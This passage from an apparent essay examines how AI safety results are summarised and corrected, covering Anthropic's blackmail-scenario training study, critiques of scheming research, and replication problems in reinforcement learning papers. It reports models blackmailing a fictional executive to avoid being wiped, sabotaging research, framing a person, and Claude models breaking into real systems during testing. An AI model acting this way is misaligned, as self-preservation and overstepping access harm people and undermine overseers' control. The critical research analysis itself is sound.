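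Some researchers doubt that models need untangling. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most individual neurons are understandable without a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that plain neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Cammarata's essay has drawn at least one careful summary, in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), which told forum readers that the idea was a "working hypothesis" and its most optimistic version "highly speculative".

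Coverage may have added to the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, but it can't fully explain any over-investment, because Smith and colleagues said they were among those who had invested heavily, and they had read the papers.

### Teaching Claude why

The other case began in 2025, when Anthropic put AI models in fictional companies and gave them access to email. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him by threatening to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials.

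In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour away. Most of their experiments used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Before the new training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% across three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation, and trained on those. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

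Training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's separate automated audits, which made the test score hard to interpret. A low score would have hidden a problem that the training had mostly left in place.

Kutasov and colleagues got a more convincing result from ordinary conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Trained on only 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model matched the best score from the test-like data. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

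This is evidence of wider scope, because giving advice in a chat is very different from acting alone with access to a company's email. But it comes only from one company's models on that company's tests. The introduction also says that the advice data reduced misbehaviour "to zero", which rounds down the rate of about 1% given in the detailed results.

### Which limits survived

Anthropic published two accounts on the same subject, a technical post by Kutasov and colleagues and a shorter one for the public, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The public post kept several of the most important limits:

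| Limit | Technical post | Public post (main text) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test-like cases didn't improve separate audits | Stated | Stated |
| Audits can't rule out catastrophic actions | Stated | Stated |
| The methods may not keep working on more capable models | Stated | Stated |
| A score of 0% guarantees nothing outside the current tests | Stated | Implied |
| The methods probably don't stop models from gaming their training rewards | Stated | Left out |
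| Other companies may get different results | Stated | Left out |
| Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test | Stated | Left out |

The last omission matters most. The public post reports that every Claude model "since Claude Haiku 4.5" has achieved a perfect score on the test, but it doesn't mention that Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios, which makes that model's score much less informative. The post does disclose this kind of training for Sonnet 4.5, and notes that it misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations.

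Outside coverage omitted more detail. Build Fast with AI's *Anthropic Reveals Claude's Hidden Reasoning* (2026) has a headline that says Anthropic "Eliminates Blackmail" but doesn't mention a test. The headline would get the worst score for scope under the coding rule for summaries. The article credits the company with cutting the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4 "from 96% to zero across its current model family", but Opus 4 is an older model, and the zero rate was measured in its successors. Anthropic had changed much else between these models, including its training environments and rewards, so the drop can't all be attributed to the new methods.

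Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* names the test and gives the figures 22%, 15% and 3%, but attributes them all to blackmail when they are averages over three kinds of misbehaviour. It also claims that reasoning beats demonstration "by a 4x margin on the same data". The responses differed, and neither obvious calculation gives 4x. The final rate was one-fifth as high with reasoning as with demonstration, and the reduction was 2.7 times as large.

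Some writers drew conclusions about subjects the research did not study. CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026) takes the results as an answer to people who think safety work is just public relations. A blog post also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) concludes that "we've been prompting AI backward", though Kutasov and colleagues studied how to train models, not how users should write prompts. gentic.news' *Anthropic Teaches Claude Why* (2026), labeled "AI-Generated", describes a new interpretability method that adds "post-hoc explanation layers" to Claude 4. Anthropic's two posts describe no such method, and the article reads like a guess based on the title.

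Two of the more careful pieces came from sources readers might not expect. The essay *Rousseau with GPUs* criticises Anthropic's view of moral education, but specifies that the blackmail occurred "in experimental scenarios". Apolo, a company blog, says that the scenarios are artificial and that nobody gives Claude such prompts in real life.

Here, the laboratory's public post left out some limits and outside writers left out others, including the fact that there was a test. With sparse autoencoders, Anthropic had stated the main limits, and outside writers made almost all the omissions.

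Seven months after the two posts, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also seen training fail to generalise and were reporting the methods that did best, so Lindsey's statement doesn't contradict them. It does count against reading their result as a general law that teaching principles works. A perfect score on the blackmail test also doesn't rule out other misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes recent incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security testing, partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

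### Blackmail and talking apes

Coverage can exaggerate dangers as well as remedies. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, published in July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

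Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Researchers relied on striking examples, often had no control condition or clear theory, and described models in words that implied human motives. Readers could then take a model's output in a contrived story as evidence of what the model wants.

People who run these tests can fairly reply that one clear case is enough to show that a model *can* do something, and that a company should know this before it gives the model access to its email. The case misleads only when someone treats it as a measure of how often the model does it. It also may not matter much whether the model has motives, since a blackmail message from a model playing a part could do as much harm as any other.

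Later work has supplied some of the missing controls. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a sabotage scenario when the AI character wasn't called Claude. They suspect that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction. That explanation supports Summerfield and colleagues' warning about motives, but it also suggests a problem developers can fix. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

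The critics have a stronger case about how researchers choose their examples. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment science team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". A vivid scenario can be a legitimate way to explain a risk, but its vividness also makes it easy to retell without the experimental conditions.

Most of the errors in these two cases exaggerate how well a remedy works. That may only reflect the choice of cases, since both papers were about methods that might make AI safer. Two hand-picked cases also can't show how often coverage exaggerates remedies or dangers. The claim that blackmail fell "from 96% to zero" exaggerates both. The 96% is the highest rate for one older model in a fictional setting, and the zero is a score on the same kind of test. A reader who takes both as rates in real use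 will be too worried about the old models and too confident in the new ones.

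## Replication, and whether corrections reach the same readers

Someone who has read that blackmail fell "from 96% to zero" will probably keep believing it until they see a more accurate account. According to premise 5, they often don't see one, because independent checks arrive late and reach fewer people than the original claim did. Even a check that appears within days can reach few readers.

### Four kinds of check

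A replication is a test of a paper's central claim by people other than its authors. Researchers also use the word for weaker or broader checks, which fail for different reasons:

| Check | What the checkers do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the code | Run the authors' code on the same data | The paper omits a step, or the authors had a lucky run |
| Re-evaluating the models | Test the models that the authors released | The score depended on how the authors tested |
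| Replication | Repeat the comparison with newly trained models, under the conditions the paper describes | The central claim may be wrong |
| Testing in a new setting | Try the method on other models or tasks | The method works less widely than readers assumed |

A successful replication can also mislead. Suppose a team compares its new method with a baseline weakened by a software bug. Anyone who re-runs the team's code will get the same scores, and may become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

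The best-documented re-tests are of training with verifiable rewards, mostly on maths problems. This is general machine learning research rather than alignment research, but it shares algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, and much of its software, with RLHF, so the same mistakes can occur in both. The size of the errors may differ because the rewards in RLHF are less exact.

### Seven popular papers

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu wrote the 2025 critique that a web page credited to the wrong university. It covers seven reinforcement learning papers, each of which had drawn between 50,000 and more than 500,000 views on X. Several reported that models improved at maths when the rewards were random or came from the models' own confidence.

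The critics took the score that each paper gave for the model before training and compared it with the score reported by the model's developers or obtained on a standardised test. They didn't train or test any models themselves. In most of the papers the starting score was too low, which made the training look more effective than it was.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them useless by design. Another paper trained a smaller version of the model on a single maths problem, and Baobao Algorithm Notes repeats its results in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* The table shows scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Its last column is the trained model's score minus the untrained model's standardised score, which is 64.3% for the larger model and 51.7% for the smaller one.

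| Paper and reward | Reported start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over standardised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards*, correct answers | 49.4% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| *Spurious Rewards*, incorrect answers | 49.4% | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| *Spurious Rewards*, random | 49.4% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| *Spurious Rewards*, answer in the right format | 49.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |
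| One training problem | 36.0% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The higher starting score cuts the gain from random rewards by more than two-thirds. The remaining gain is only just outside the unpaired margin of error, about 5.8 points for 500 problems. The gain from a single training problem is still large, although the smaller model's standardised score varied a lot between runs.

The standardised scores come from a study that Prabhu co-supervised, so the critics' source wasn't fully independent. A reader on an alignment forum checked the 64.3% figure and doubted it because the model's developers had published 55.4%. The critics replied that 55.4% was for the full set of MATH problems, and that two other papers gave 63.6% and 64.8% for MATH-500.

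The same reader raised the harder objection that a better way of testing might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, in which case the original gain would be correct. To rule this out, someone would have to test both models the same way, which the critics had not done.

Shao and colleagues supplied most of the answer themselves. In an appendix, they tested the untrained model with five different prompts:

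| Prompt | Score before training |
|---|---|
| The model's default | 49.4% |
| A short label saying that a maths problem follows | 55.8% |
| The prompt from the standardised test | 61.6% |
| The prompt from another training project | 63.2% |
| Meaningless placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum") | 68.8% |

The placeholder text alone brought the untrained model within two points of its score after training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each prompt, and its final scores were similar with three of them (the default, the short label and the other project's). A better prompt therefore raised the score before training much more than the score afterwards, which shrank the gain from training.

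*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, describes their results as "robust across multiple prompts". That is fair for the model's final performance, but not for how much it improves. The team had argued from the start that random rewards bring out abilities the model already has, and a prompt that does the same is good evidence for this. The critique does more damage to the popular version of the finding, that a model can learn to reason from random rewards.

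### Which gains survive a standard test

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) produced the standardised scores in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by re-evaluating released models with the same software, suitable prompts and repeated runs. They first measured how much scores change for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. On AIME 2024, a maths competition with only 30 questions, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores on small tests like this one had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds, and running the same model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

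They then compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the models those had started from. These are some of the gains, in percentage points:

| Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| Oat-Zero, 7B | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. DeepScaleR's gains held up. The last two models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no instruction training. They improved a great deal on MATH-500 but still scored below the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions, which reached 82.9%.

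Hochlehnert and colleagues may have been slightly too strict with STILL-3, which they say showed no significant improvement. With ten runs of each model, the margin from variation between runs is about 4.5 points, and STILL-3 gained 6.0 on AIME 2024. The gain looks real for those 30 questions, but most of it disappeared on the 2025 questions, so it is weak evidence of improvement in maths generally.

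They also overstate their own result in places, so people who summarise corrections need to read the tables too. In the caption of their main table, they write that models trained with reinforcement learning "do not yield meaningful performance gains", directly below rows with gains of 12 to 15 points. They also write that the model Open Reasoner Zero beat the instruction-trained version of Qwen on every test, but it scored 31.6% on the Minerva test, where the Qwen model scored 34.9%.

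### When random rewards help

Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything on average, because if every answer has the same chance of a reward, no change to the model can raise its expected reward. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. They calculate that clipping biases the updates towards answers the model was already likely to give. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it never runs, and it was right 61% of the time when it did this and 28% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of its answers that included code from 65% to over 90%.

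Oertell, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model. Under GRPO, random rewards raised its score with one seed and lowered it with another. Two algorithms that don't clip, RLOO and REBEL, left the score roughly flat. This supports clipping as the cause, but suggests that the improvement is less dependable than Shao and colleagues found when they averaged over several seeds.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked when this and similar surprises hold. Their answer is that they hold mostly where the model is already good at the task, which they call "model-task alignment". (The phrase has nothing to do with AI alignment.) They measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is correct. If a model gives *n* answers and *c* of them are correct, the estimate is

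$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, a model that gets 2 of 10 answers right has a pass@5 of 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A high value means the model can often find the answer but doesn't do so reliably, and training can fix this without teaching it anything new.

Wu and colleagues trained two general-purpose models with different rewards. BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, and Operation is one part of a puzzle test called KOR-Bench.

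| Model and test | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 38.6% | 49.1% | 32.1% |

Correct rewards helped in every row of the table. Random rewards helped Qwen at maths and both models on Operation, where Wu and colleagues had found high pass@k scores. Random rewards did harm elsewhere.

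*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes instead that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues agree that this is likely for maths. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21% of the questions word for word, compared with 4% for Llama. But neither model could complete any of the Operation questions, and random rewards still raised both models' scores on those questions, so leaked test data can't be the whole explanation.

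The objection about starting scores also applies to this study. Wu and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B a starting score of 40.8% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same untrained model. After training with random rewards, it scored 57.5%, still below the standardised starting score. In maths, random rewards may therefore only have undone the effects of an unsuitable prompt. The Operation results are better evidence, although no one seems to have checked those starting scores.

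### A bug in the baseline

Software bugs, like prompts, can weaken a baseline. Several teams have proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine supervised training and reinforcement learning, and reported better scores than the usual approach of doing one after the other. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this apparent advantage to two software bugs.

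The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, developers often split each batch of examples into smaller pieces, compute the adjustments for each piece, and add them up before changing the model. When one memory-saving option was on, DeepSpeed used only the adjustments from the first piece. Training ran without an error message but produced a somewhat worse model.

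The second bug made the OpenRLHF library average the loss incorrectly. Suppose one piece of a batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1. The buggy code would average the two averages and get 1.5, which gives short answers far too much weight.

Limozin and colleagues retrained the supervised baseline with each fix, using three seeds each time:

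| Software | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3% |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| A separate library without either bug | 53.8% |

The mixed-policy methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the main bug lowered only the baseline score they were compared against. With the bugs fixed, the two-stage approach averaged 57.0% on six maths tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 3.8 points more than the best published mixed-policy score. With Llama-3.1-8B, its lead was 22.2 points.

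Those leads are less certain than they look. Limozin and colleagues rebuilt only two of the five rival methods and ran each once, and both scored lower than their developers had reported. They used published scores for the other three. The strongest rival, SRFT, had a weak baseline because of its training settings rather than a bug, and it still led by 2.6 points on tests outside maths. But the most important finding here doesn't depend on the rivals. Supervised training alone, done correctly, averaged 52.2% on the maths tests, more than the 50.1% that LUFFY, one of the mixed-policy methods, scored in its developers' own report.

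The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024, so it went unnoticed for about a year and a half. It could have affected preference training too, because TRL, which also supports DPO, can run on DeepSpeed with the same option. No one seems to have checked whether any published comparison of DPO variants used that option.

### Ten alignment papers

The re-tests of DPO variants and sparse autoencoders show that alignment researchers do check one another's work, but how often they do so is much less clear. The only direct count comes from a pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, for which Navaie (2026) coded ten papers: four on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

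With no positive cases among *n* papers, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

For ten papers this gives 28%. The pilot therefore can't rule out that more than a quarter of alignment papers are independently checked, which would be fairly common. This means it doesn't establish Navaie's conclusion that independent checking "cannot be common" in the field. Navaie was also the only coder, and the paper proposes a code of conduct that would require independent checks. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is under way.

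The measure is a bigger problem for premise 5. A new paper can hardly cite a replication of its own central claim, because nobody else has had time to do one. The pilot therefore shows that alignment researchers seldom arrange an outside check before they publish. To find out whether checks come later, someone would have to search the literature that followed each paper. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* did this for medicine and found an eligible replication for 24 of 89 highly cited studies. If alignment had a similar rate, most of its well-known claims would have no replication, but nobody has measured alignment's rate.

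### Who hears about a correction

Critics responded quickly to the popular claims about random rewards. Chandak and colleagues probably published their critique before the paper reached arXiv, since the figures they quote differ slightly from those in the arXiv version of 12 June 2025 and apparently come from an earlier release. *Reasoning or Memorization?* followed in July and the first version of *Mirage or Method?* in August. The DeepSpeed bug took far longer to find, perhaps because the baseline scores did not look surprising.

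This fits the best argument against premise 5, which is that claims that get more attention also get more scrutiny. If researchers mainly check well-known claims, most unchecked claims will be ones that few people rely on. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* simulates such a policy, in which scientists replicate a finding only once it ranks in roughly the top tenth by citations. The policy saves a lot of work, but it protects readers only if they hear the result of the check.

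It is hard to establish whether corrections reach the same readers. Chandak and colleagues counted the views of the seven papers, but nobody seems to have published a count for the critique. Some secondary coverage did mention it, including a podcast on AI news. In its summary *Spurious Rewards*, the research team at the chip company Graphcore put the criticism near the top, added a column of adjusted gains and advised readers to take the claims with a "pinch of salt". Readers who first learned of the paper from that summary therefore saw the correction alongside the claim.

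An article in Baobao Algorithm Notes stated the correction more strongly than the critics had. It says the training methods "contribute little or no genuine gain", but training with correct rewards still raised the score by 14 points over the standardised starting score. The article also says that a gain of 26.5 points shrinks to about 5, but the 26.5 came from rewarding the model's most common answer, while the 5 is consistent with random rewards.

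Authors can correct the paper itself, where later readers will see the correction. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised the abstract of *Spurious Rewards* to say that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, keeps this sentence, and its plain-language summary recommends that other researchers use random rewards as a control. But both abstracts still give the gain as 21.4 points without mentioning the starting score or the prompt. Someone who takes only that number will repeat the uncorrected claim.

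A software fix reaches the most people, since it helps even those who never hear about the error. DeepSpeed's maintainers accepted the fix that Limozin and colleagues submitted, so anyone who installs a current version will train better baselines, but the tables in earlier papers remain unchanged.

### Citations after a failed replication

The best-known evidence on whether corrections reach readers comes from other sciences. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used three replication projects to compare citations of 80 papers from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. They counted a paper as replicated if the new experiment found a significant effect in the same direction. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more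 a year. The gap did not close after the projects published their results, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

That last figure is the most relevant to premise 5, because it suggests that most researchers who cited a failed paper either hadn't heard about the failure or didn't think it worth mentioning. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy worded the first figure confusingly, writing that papers that replicate are cited "153 times less" when they meant 153 fewer citations. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the phrase, which read literally would mean that a failed paper gets 153 citations for every one a successful paper gets. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* reported the figure correctly.

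In a 2024 blog post that borrows the paper's title, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to the wording. He preferred a ratio, such as 1.5 or 2 times as many citations. Carol Ting, whose letter prompted the post, made a more basic objection, and Gelman agreed with it. She argued that one failed replication doesn't make a finding false, so it is a mistake to sort papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether a single new experiment reached significance.

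A commenter on the post suspected that the projects had picked famous papers that looked likely to fail, which would create a link between citations and failure to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had anticipated this and used only projects with objective rules for choosing papers. They also state that their data can't establish causes. However, *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations don't predict whether a psychology finding replicates, and *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020 got about 30% more citations. Machine learning may be more like systems biology, because researchers who build on a method usually have to get it to work first.

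In a later study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found some sign of correction in the citations of 228 psychology papers that had failed a replication. After accounting for each paper's age and year of publication, they estimated that the failure was associated with a 14% drop, from about 24 citations a year to 21. The drop grew over time.

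Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated successfully, so some of the 14% drop in citations might have happened anyway. After the replication projects, citations in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's regression fell by about nine a year for papers that had failed and by about eight for papers that had passed. Even if the failed replications caused the whole drop that Clark and colleagues found, the papers still received 86% of their expected citations.

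These studies cover researchers citing work in their own field, who have more reason than most people to know about a failed replication. None covers alignment or the readers of newsletters and posts. Casual readers are probably no better informed than the researchers, but that is an inference.

### Errors that readers find

Secondary coverage also helps find errors. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text-based games that tests whether AI agents behave ethically while pursuing points. The MACHIAVELLI paper reported that agents trained to maximise reward were less moral than agents that acted at random. A member of a research engineers' club tried to reproduce the benchmark, read the code, and posted two objections on an alignment forum.

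The published scores cover only 30 of the games, which the developers selected because points and harm went together in them. An agent that collects more points in these games will tend to do more harm almost by definition. The developers disclosed the selection in one sentence of the paper, and it is a sensible way to study conflicts between reward and ethics. But their finding applies to games with such a conflict, not to reward-seeking in general.

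The second objection concerned the comparison between trained agents and language models. The trained agents took 50,000 steps in each of 16 parallel copies of a game, for a total of 800,000 steps, or about 8,000 attempts at about 100 steps a game. The language models got one attempt, with no practice and no memory of earlier scenes. A reader who saw only the results chart would have no reason to suspect this difference.

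This was a check of the code and design, not a replication, and it took one careful reader with a reason to look. The forum let that person publish a criticism too short for a paper where people who might use the benchmark could see it. Similarly, a forum reader pointed out the gap in Chandak and colleagues' argument. That reader first thought the critique refuted the seven papers, but concluded after the exchange that it showed only that their evidence was too weak to support confident claims.

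Newsletters can deliver criticism even earlier. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah kept his summary of a paper separate from his opinion of it, so readers could tell the authors' claims from his doubts. Everyone who received the summary also received the opinion, whereas a later correction might not reach all the same readers. But even an expert could not have found the DeepSpeed bug by reading a paper that used DeepSpeed, because the authors didn't know the bug was there. Limozin and colleagues confirmed it by training the same model with different software and comparing the results.

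## From repeated summaries to a shared belief

Even if all five premises are true, the field might not believe anything false. Readers may discount what they see in digests, and the people who choose training methods may trust their own experiments more. A researcher can also be overconfident about a method that works, for example by being 99% sure that it works when the evidence justifies 75% confidence.

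### What it means for a field to believe something

"The field believes that SimPO beats DPO" could mean at least three things, and each needs its own measurement:

| Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Most researchers privately think so | Ask a random sample, anonymously, how probable it is |
| Papers state it without argument | Collect sentences about it from a sample of papers, and count how many treat it as settled and what they cite |
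| People act on it | Check training recipes, software defaults and grant decisions |

The three can differ. For example, Nvidia used DPO or a variant after its own researchers had found PPO slightly better. Private opinions may also go unpublished. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with 17 experts, starts from the observation that many ideas exist "only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations".

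Citation counts measure none of the three. They don't separate agreement from criticism, and they leave out everyone who has an opinion on the subject but doesn't write papers about it.

### What researchers say when asked

The best example of measuring private opinion comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 active researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues would agree.

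| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | about 48% |

These results count against the argument about secondary coverage. Researchers were more sceptical of their own literature than they thought their colleagues were, so credulity in public discussion doesn't prove that people are credulous in private. Michael and colleagues quote two philosophers who had surveyed their own field and suggested that received wisdom may rest on "what most people think most people think".

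Part of the gap probably comes from the method. Respondents predicted by choosing one of five bands, and anyone with no idea could reasonably pick the middle one, which pulls the average towards 50%. The sample also covered only about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. The survey was done before ChatGPT, so the percentages don't show what the field thinks now.

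*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations of models' abilities and behaviour, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. They predicted one another's preferences among research directions well, but they were wrong about some of their colleagues' other opinions. For instance, most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, yet they thought their colleagues did.

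That survey came out on 3 May 2024, and Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet's features later that month. Coverage of the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration therefore can't explain the enthusiasm for interpretability, though coverage of earlier work might.

Berg and colleagues asked which directions were promising, not which methods work. A researcher can think interpretability is the most promising direction and also think that none of its current tools is reliable. *Expert Survey* likewise asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI safety and security research. Nobody seems to have polled alignment researchers on whether particular methods work.

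A poll would have to define "work" carefully. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked forum readers whether robust alignment requires action during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One reader objected that this was the wrong question because no current approach would work. Another pointed out that people use "AI alignment" for very different goals. A question such as "Does SimPO beat DPO by at least two points on this test after equal tuning?" would avoid both problems.

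Such a poll could also measure overconfidence if researchers gave their probabilities before someone re-tested the claims. Suppose they were 85% confident on average about 50 claims, and only 30, or 60%, held up. The margin of error would be about 14 points, so the researchers would clearly have been too confident.

### One paper, five digests

Repetition can make readers overconfident by leading them to count the same evidence more than once. Under Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply the odds of a claim by the strength of the new evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

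Suppose a reader thinks a method is as likely to work as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A paper then reports a result that is three times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. This result should raise the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. But if the reader sees the result in five digests and counts each as a new study, they multiply the odds by 3 five times and reach 243 to 1, or 99.6%, even though there was only one experiment.

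Most readers would probably discount the repeats to some extent. If the first digest counts fully and each later one counts for a fraction *w* of a new study, the odds after *n* digests are

$$3^{\,1+(n-1)w}$$

| Weight of each repeat (*w*) | Odds after five digests | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a new study) | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| 0.25 | 9 to 1 | 90.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 to 1 | 82.3% |
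| 0 (a pure repeat) | 3 to 1 | 75.0% |

Discounting repeats by a fixed amount only delays the error. Even if each repeat had a weight of 0.1, a reader who met the same result 51 times would be more than 99.8% sure. A reader who gave each repeat half the weight of the one before would do better, because the weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2. That reader's odds could never pass 9 to 1.

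Some repeated summaries do deserve weight. A newsletter writer who has rerun the experiment adds new evidence, and an expert who read the methods section and found no fault adds a little. Five digests are also good evidence that the paper reports the result, but they add almost no evidence that the result is right.

Ignoring all agreement between sources would be a mistake too. If five teams ran separate experiments of the same strength, 99.6% would be correct, and a reader who dismissed four of them as repetition would stay at 75%. To weigh agreement correctly, readers need to know where each account came from, which digests often omit. For example, the two websites that carried the same SimPO instruction file looked like two sources.

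The calculation shows only how large the error could be. Measuring the actual error would take an experiment in which some alignment researchers read one digest of a paper, others read five, and everyone then estimated the probability that the method works.

### Copying choices without seeing the evidence

A group can also reach a wrong conclusion when everyone in it reasons correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has one piece of private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

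Suppose engineers are choosing whether to adopt a new training method that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each has run a small test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The first engineer follows her own test. The second can infer her result from her choice. If his test agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

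If the first two engineers adopt the method, the third should adopt it too, even if her own test went badly. The first adoption implies one good result and the second probably implies another, and together these outweigh her bad one. But because she would adopt the method whatever her result, later engineers learn nothing about her test from her choice. The fourth engineer is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and so never pass it on.

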